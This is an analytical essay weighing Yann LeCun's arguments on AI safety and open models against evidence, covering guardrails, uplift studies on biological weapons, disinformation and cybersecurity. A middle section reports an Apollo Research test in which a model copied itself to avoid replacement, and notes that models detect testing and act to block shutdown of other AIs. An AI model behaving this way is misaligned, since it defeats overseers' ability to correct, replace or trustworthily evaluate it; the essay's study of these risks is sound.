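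Searching through many plans makes prediction errors more dangerous. If a robot compares thousands of plans and picks the one with the best score, it will tend to pick plans whose harm the world model underestimates, because that error improves a plan's score. LeCun listed planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve. He also suggested planning for the worst plausible outcome. If the plausible chance of harm ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, the robot would use 0.5 and go round.

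That works only if the model represents its own uncertainty. RoboJEPA predicts a single future and gives no range. *From Generation to Simulation* describes a version of JEPA that represents several possible futures, but researchers had studied it only in theory and in toy experiments.

The summary may also omit details that matter for safety. A JEPA learns to leave out what it can't predict, and a child's next movement is hard to predict. If the summary leaves out the child, a guardrail that works from the summary can't account for harm to the child.

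### Penalties, limits and laws

LeCun compared guardrails with laws, which he called "basically cost functions". Laws influence what people and companies choose to do by threatening them with financial penalties or prison. But people break laws when they expect to gain more than they lose, and a rich company can treat a fine as a business expense. In the 2019 thread, LeCun himself said that society's control over corporations and governments occasionally fails, and called this a more immediate threat to humanity than AI.

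The comparison therefore supports a weaker claim than "cannot deviate". A guardrail of this kind makes harm less attractive, but a large enough gain can still outweigh it. This is true even if the guardrails are "immutable", as LeCun's slides call them, because that only means the robot can't change the penalty.

Unlike a penalty, a hard limit makes the planner throw out any plan that breaks it before comparing the rest. Suppose the limit is a 0.02 chance of harm. With the correct prediction of 0.5, the robot can't push past the person even to save an hour. With the mistaken prediction of 0.01, pushing is still allowed. So a hard limit removes the need to set a penalty, but it still depends on accurate predictions. A limit of zero wouldn't help, because a robot carrying hot coffee near people always has some chance of hurting them and would have to stand still.

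LeCun said that designers could add guardrails at a low level or a high one. At a low level, they could fit a motor too weak to knock anyone over, which would protect people whatever the world model predicted. This is the most dependable kind of guardrail, but it works only for simple physical harms and wouldn't, for example, stop an assistant from giving disastrous financial advice.

### Turbojets and gradual progress

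LeCun said that safe systems would take years of careful engineering. Human-level AI would not arrive on a single day; machines would get smarter step by step, and engineers would add guardrails as they went. He compared this to the development of jet engines. Nobody put 200 passengers on the first turbojet, and early jet airliners needed four engines in case one failed, while today two are enough to fly halfway round the world. Kahn reports that LeCun's father was an aeronautical engineer, and that LeCun was confident people wouldn't give great power to systems they hadn't thoroughly tested in simulated environments.

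This is a good account of how engineering usually makes things safe, and it is a reply to people who expect a superintelligence to appear overnight. But it depends on early failures being small enough to learn from. LeCun acknowledged that early jetliners lost wings. Those crashes killed the people on board, but others could study the wreckage. Bengio objected in 2019 that as systems become more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

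Testing may also become less reliable. A jet engine runs the same way whether or not it is being inspected, but Bengio told the podcast host Wiblin in April 2026 that leading AI models often detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

Competition could also rush the process. In 2024 the interviewer asked LeCun whether a race for profit might get in the way of safety. He said he couldn't speak for other companies, and turned to Meta's policy of releasing its models. Bengio thinks companies have good commercial reasons to cut corners even when this is bad for everyone.

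### The disagreement with Hinton and Bengio

LeCun attributed his friends' disagreement with him mostly to their lives and outlook. He said Hinton had spent his career looking for the brain's learning procedure and had long doubted that it was backpropagation, the method that trains today's neural networks by working backwards from their errors. In 2023 the success of LLMs convinced Hinton that backpropagation might be enough, and LeCun said this left Hinton with no research to do. Bengio had watched governments do too little about climate change and feared they would do the same with AI. LeCun granted that "there is something to be said for that", and mentioned only briefly that both men also worry about systems smarter than people.

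Hinton's own explanation is instrumental convergence. He told Quanta Magazine that an intelligent agent able to set subgoals will realise "it needs to survive in order to achieve the goals we gave it". This argument doesn't depend on whether LLMs have feelings, since it also applies to Russell's coffee machine, which has none.

Bengio told Wiblin that models learn to imitate people in training, so they may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward the answers people like, which he said teaches models to win approval rather than to do what people want. Bengio thinks that both stages produce hidden goals, and that companies are failing to keep up as they try to patch them. He considers even a 1% chance of disaster unacceptable, though he doesn't say that disaster is certain.

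Three years after feeling "desperate", he told Fortune (2026) that he was very confident people could build AI without hidden goals. His proposal, Scientist AI, would learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, without preferring one answer over another. It would first be used to check other systems by estimating the chance that a proposed action does harm, the estimate that the coffee robot got wrong.

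Bengio and LeCun are therefore closer than their public quarrel suggests. Both think the way companies train LLMs can't make them reliably safe, and both want to build safety into a new design. LeCun was also partly right about Bengio's distrust of institutions. Bengio now thinks people using AI to seize power may be a more likely disaster than AI escaping control, because he sees a technical fix for loss of control. But his design is as unproven as LeCun's. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, had raised about $35 million by April 2026, and a full-scale version of his design would cost billions.

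### What misbehaving language models can show

In July 2025 Hinton told an audience in London about a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning it would be replaced. He concluded that it really didn't want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine traced the story to tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models. The researchers had told the model to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and said that nothing else mattered. They then let it find an email that explained the replacement and how it could copy itself. Hinton said his source was a paragraph in Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models, so the magazine may have described a different test from the one he meant.

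The magazine concluded that the model cared about being shut down only because a human had told it to care. But in the prompt the magazine quotes, the human told the model to care about renewable energy. The model copied itself as a means to that end, as Omohundro and Russell would predict. The test also fits LeCun's argument, since an instruction to pursue one goal at all costs is the kind of objective he calls moronic. It doesn't show how often a model with ordinary instructions would do the same. Bengio told Wiblin about models that act to stop people from shutting down other AIs, a behavior he thinks they may have learned by imitating humans.

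None of this directly tests LeCun's design, because these systems are LLMs, which he also calls unsafe. According to Kahn, he told reporters in 2023 that people who found LLMs unsafe were right, but that LLMs were not the future. In a 2025 talk quoted by Language Log, he said that developers make LLMs safe by fine-tuning, when the systems should be safe by design.

His mathematical argument for this is weaker. If each token has a chance e of taking an answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, a 500-token answer would be right less than 1% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. Today's models often notice and correct their mistakes, and couldn't write long proofs or finish day-long programming tasks if they didn't. But a model that can correct its errors still might not always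 do what people want, so LeCun may be right that LLMs are unsafe even though this argument fails.

At VivaTech in 2024, LeCun said that current technology posed no danger of extinction. His claim depends on what LLMs can't do, so it gets weaker as they improve. This is a problem because people are still using LLMs, including as agents that act on their own. Objective-driven AI can't solve that problem until someone builds it and tests its guardrails.

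## Studies and field reports: the case for open models

When asked in 2024 about a race for profit, LeCun pointed to Meta's policy of publishing its models. He defended the policy with a study, download figures and reports from colleagues. Most of this evidence is easier to check than a five-year forecast or a design nobody has built.

### Faults, secrecy, start-ups and languages

LeCun argued that open models are safer because more people can find a model's faults if anyone can download it. Researchers who have the parameters can run the model privately, change it and measure the result, while outsiders can only send questions to a closed model. In July 2025 the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked him whether there was any evidence yet that openness makes AI safer. According to Digital Watch's transcript, LeCun cited the record of open-source software, where more people look at the code and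 bugs are fixed faster, and the academic safety studies that open models had made possible.

Open models do help research. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces an American open model, describes using three other developers' open models to grade some of the company's biology tests. The comparison with software is weaker, because nobody can read billions of parameters and correct a fault the way a programmer can with a line of code. Even if the developer corrects the model, the copies people have already downloaded stay the same.

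LeCun also argued that secrecy slows research. From FAIR's beginning in 2013, he wanted its researchers to publish papers and code as fast as they could. In *Open Science* he said that this attracted good scientists, raised the standard of their work and pushed Google to be more open. He said it also helped inside Meta, because a product team would be embarrassed to learn that hundreds of companies were using a FAIR tool it had ignored. He thought the industry's growing secrecy would delay whatever comes after LLMs. Progress hasn't obviously slowed since then, and the companies behind the mathematical results of 2026 kept their models private. More openness might have made progress faster, but there is no way to test that.

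LeCun's economic argument was that many start-ups at the fair couldn't work on AI without Llama or open models from Mistral, a Paris company. He expected AI to become a common platform like the internet, which runs largely on open-source software.

LeCun gave two examples of people the big companies might not serve. A project in India was fine-tuning Llama to speak and understand the country's 22 official languages. In Senegal, a former FAIR colleague had founded Kera Health, a start-up that adapts open models to give medical information in French, Wolof and other local languages. LeCun said Senegal has five doctors for every 100,000 people, and that a system people can talk to would also help those who can't read.

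Open models suit this work because a developer who has the parameters can add a language that the original company had no commercial reason to support. Meta (2024) described similar projects that month, including Meditron, a medical model that researchers at the Swiss university EPFL and at Yale adapted from Llama 3 within a day of its release. People who favour open models chose these examples, and neither Meta nor LeCun reported whether any patient got better care.

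### The 170 million downloads

LeCun told the audience that Llama 3 had 1.2 million downloads in its first week and, he thought, 170 million in four weeks. Meta (2024) confirmed the smaller figure on 25 April, a week after the release. But in its May post, Meta gave "more than 170 million" as the total for all its Llama models, including those from 2023, so LeCun had evidently attributed the downloads of every Llama model to Llama 3.

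Meta's download totals are also hard to reconcile. At the end of August, Meta (2024) put the total at nearly 350 million, which implies more than 50 million downloads a month since May. But it reported only "more than 20 million" for the latest month. Both figures can be true only if downloads were much higher in early summer or Meta changed how it counted. The total later passed a billion, according to Thurrott's *Meta Announces 1 Billion Downloads for its Open-Source Llama AI Models*.

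LeCun wondered aloud whether 170 million people could run an LLM. There could be fewer users than downloads, since one company's servers may download the same file many times. The figures show that Llama spread widely, but they don't show what people did with it or whether it was safe.

### Biological weapons

LeCun said that an LLM gives a would-be attacker little more information than "a good search engine and access to a library" would, and cited a study by RAND, an American research institute. He didn't give its title, but his description fits *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024).

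Mouton and colleagues had 12 teams of three researchers play attackers and write a plan for one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two had the internet plus an LLM. The teams had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Eight experts then scored the plans from 1 to 9, four of them on the biology and four on the operation, and the researchers combined the two scores:

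viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula penalises a plan that is strong on only one side. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a viability of 2.37, compared with a simple average of 2.88.

Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with an LLM averaged 3.30. If LLMs made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No team wrote a plan that the experts considered satisfactory.

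The result supports LeCun, but comparing four teams with eight is too small a test to detect a modest effect. Mouton and colleagues thought that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had an LLM. One of the two models refused many questions, a limit that an attacker could remove from an open model by downloading it and training it not to refuse. The other model answered more readily, but its teams did no better. The study covered only planning. Its models dated from the summer of 2023 and were nearly a year old when LeCun cited the study as evidence about LLMs "as they exist today".

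Later trials were larger, and their results differed between computer work and laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based biology tasks. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices weren't using them to their full ability.

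In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Half had access to the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. Only 5.2% of the LLM group completed the main series of tasks, against 6.6% of the internet-only group, though the LLM group got further through most of the intermediate steps. The researchers estimated that an LLM made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

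LeCun's comparison with a search engine therefore fails for work at a computer, but it roughly held for novices in a laboratory in 2025. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

Two further studies also disagree. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had people with a little scientific training write attack plans with and without a model. They confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones. At RAND itself, Brent and McKelvey reported in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that three models from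 2024 gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus. One of the three was Meta's open Llama 3.1, released two months after LeCun's interview. Brent and McKelvey judged the models' advice but didn't have novices follow it, so their study is weaker evidence than a trial.

AI companies have taken precautions without waiting for conclusive evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic training make such weapons. OpenAI did the same with its ChatGPT agent in July. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 with strong biology safeguards and limited Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model, to organisations that apply. These decisions show that the companies take the risk seriously, but they don't establish how large it is.

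Reflection AI faced the same decision with Beam, a model it could not recall once released. Beam answered 52% of the questions on a virology test correctly, while human experts scored 21.1% and the best of the 13 open models scored 56.4%. The company still rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", which it defines as adding no material threat compared with similar open models. That is reasonable for a single release, since an attacker could use one of the others. But if each developer can go slightly further than the last, open models as a group could become much more dangerous without any single release counting as a material threat.

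### Disinformation

LeCun said that fake text "doesn't seem to have much of an effect", and that Meta's content moderators had seen no surge in attempts to spread disinformation with LLMs. He argued that disinformation is harder to spread than to make. He said the conspiracy movement QAnon was "just two guys" whose sympathisers passed their claims on. But he called fake images, video and audio "a real danger", and expected the industry to develop ways to authenticate real material and label fakes.

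Nobody outside Meta could check what its moderators had seen, and the moderators could miss good fake text because it is hard to recognise. A week after LeCun's interview, OpenAI reported that five covert campaigns had used its models and that none had gained a much larger audience by doing so. In December 2024, Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers had rated during that year's major elections. Both companies have an interest in playing down the problem, but their reports are consistent with what LeCun said.

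*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from outside the companies. The researchers studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it began using AI. With AI, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers found them as persuasive as the old ones. So AI had made disinformation easier to produce. This doesn't contradict LeCun, because the researchers didn't show that the site reached more people.

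A campaign with money can buy its audience. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns and their supporters spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab. Many of these ads weren't disinformation, and some just used AI in place of stock footage. But of 220 AI-made videos that the Wesleyan Media Project had found by mid-October, more than 70% didn't disclose that they used AI. LeCun was probably right that the bottleneck is reaching an audience, and too hopeful about labelling.

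### Cybersecurity

The interviewer also asked whether open models raised a cybersecurity problem, and mentioned that the British government and its intelligence allies had published something on it. LeCun said "No, not particularly", arguing that people could misuse open and closed models equally, and then returned to the topic of disinformation.

A company that runs a closed model can watch for attacks, block accounts and add filters. It can't do any of this once an attacker has the model's parameters, which anyone can download if the model is open.

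In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability, so that they could use it to secure their software. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The review supports Anthropic's concern but does not establish how much damage a wider release would have done. It also suggests that a restriction like this gives defenders months, rather than years, before other developers catch up.

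At VivaTech that June, LeCun shrugged when Levy raised the danger to computer security. He said he was not a security expert but doubted that any expert really believed in the danger. Email had also brought scams and spam, he said, and people had found solutions. Spam filters are a fair example of defending against misuse without restricting the technology, but they could improve gradually because each message that got through did little harm, whereas a break-in at a hospital does much more.

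### Meta's interest and its retreat

LeCun's case for openness suited his employer, Meta, which makes its money from advertising rather than from selling access to models. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta used Llama in its advertising tools and its smart glasses' assistant, though some investors couldn't see how giving the model away would make money. Free models could still help Meta by attracting outside improvements and making it harder for competitors to charge high prices.

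His arguments may still be right, and there is good evidence that he believed them. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, Meta's leaders debated every week whether to open Llama 2, and LeCun and the company's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, argued vehemently for it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, eventually agreed. LeCun has continued to make the same case since leaving Meta.

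Meta itself did not keep to its policy of openness. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A year later LeCun told Levy that it was "a bit sad" that Meta's ethos had changed, and attributed the change to competition. This undercuts his 2024 answer about the profit-driven race, in which he offered Meta's openness as a reason not to worry.

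### China

The 2024 interviewer asked whether LeCun still favoured openness given the tense relations with China. He replied that even partial restrictions on access would slow everyone's progress. He thought the West would stay ahead because technical knowledge spreads fastest in places like Silicon Valley. He said that it spreads more slowly in China because so much is run from the top, and that a government nervous about AI isolates the country's developers further.

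LeCun also argued that the West gains from Chinese research. His example was ResNet, a design for image recognition that Kaiming He and colleagues developed at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. LeCun called the ResNet paper the most cited in science. Kaiming He later worked at Meta and then became a professor at MIT.

By 2026 the leading open models were Chinese. Reflection AI describes Beam as an advance for Western open models, but compares it with the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, and a third Chinese model, Kimi K3, scored highest on two of its biology tests. Chinese developers had become better at sharing their models than the American companies LeCun expected to stay ahead. This fits his theory that openness speeds progress, but he was wrong about which country's developers would be more open.

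His point about learning from China has held up. In July 2025 he said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had learned from Llama, and that Meta had in turn picked up "a few tricks" from DeepSeek and Qwen. Thompson asked how he could want the West to lead and still give its models away. LeCun answered that ideas leak anyway, so secrecy would only delay China while slowing the West, and that what matters is who turns ideas into products fastest. This argument is about speed and doesn't justify publishing a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands.

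### The printing press and the charge against Anthropic

LeCun restated his case more fiercely at VivaTech in June 2026. He compared restrictions on AI with the resistance of the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire to the printing press. Printing led to two centuries of religious conflict in Europe, he said, but also to mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism. He concluded that anyone who blocks AI because it seems dangerous is "a medieval obscurantist". *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes a speech at the United Nations in which he repeated the comparison and said that people had "very widely overstated" the risks from cyberattacks and bioweapons.

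The comparison works best for a chatbot that answers questions from published knowledge. It fits an agent less well, because a book can only describe how to break into a computer. LeCun also conceded in the UN speech that LLMs can invent new things "a little bit" in mathematics and coding, and coding is the skill that matters most for cyberattacks.

At VivaTech, LeCun accused Anthropic and a few other companies of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", but didn't name any bill. Anthropic's stated position is narrower. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that open release was fine for smaller models but would become very dangerous if it continued as models grew. In September 2025 the company endorsed SB 53, a Californian bill that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't ban open models.

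LeCun's charge is exaggerated, but his worry has some basis. A rule requiring developers to keep control of their most powerful models would in effect forbid publishing them. Anthropic also sells access to its models, so it would benefit from limits on free competitors, just as Meta benefited from free models.

### Tapestry

LeCun has long considered misuse a smaller danger than a few companies controlling what people read, and he said so on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He expects people to get nearly all their information from AI assistants. Since every assistant has some bias, he wants many of them, for the same reason a democracy needs many newspapers.

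In June 2026, the week before LeCun spoke, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "all foreign nationals", according to Maddyness. The order helped his case, because a government can cut people off from a model that a company runs, but not from one they have already downloaded. This is the best argument both for and against open models, since nobody can recall a dangerous one either.

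LeCun's answer is Project Tapestry, which he launched in April 2026 with the AI Alliance, a non-profit that promotes open AI. Countries, universities and companies would train one shared model without handing over their data. Each participant would train a copy on its own computers and send back only the parameters. This method is called federated learning. In its simplest version, a coordinator averages the copies, giving more weight to those trained on more data, and sends out the result for another round. If one participant's copy has 0.2 for a parameter and another, trained on a third as much data, has 0.6, the new value is (3 × 0.2 + 0.6) ÷ 4 = 0.3. Anyone could fine-tune the finished model for their own language and values.

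This protects the data only partly, because researchers have recovered pieces of training data from parameters and from the updates that participants exchange. The project also has to compete on quality. LeCun told the UN that people will use the best system available, and that the models countries have built on their own are "good" but "not great". He had tried to interest Meta's leaders in the idea without success.

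Tapestry held its first workshop in Paris in early May, with participants from Europe, the Emirates and several Asian countries, and from Nvidia, IBM and other hardware companies. When Levy asked when it would happen, LeCun said "It's happening now" and pointed to national models such as Switzerland's Apertus and the Emirates' K2. Those models show that smaller countries can train one, but they were separate projects, and LeCun told the UN that getting everybody to work together was still a problem.
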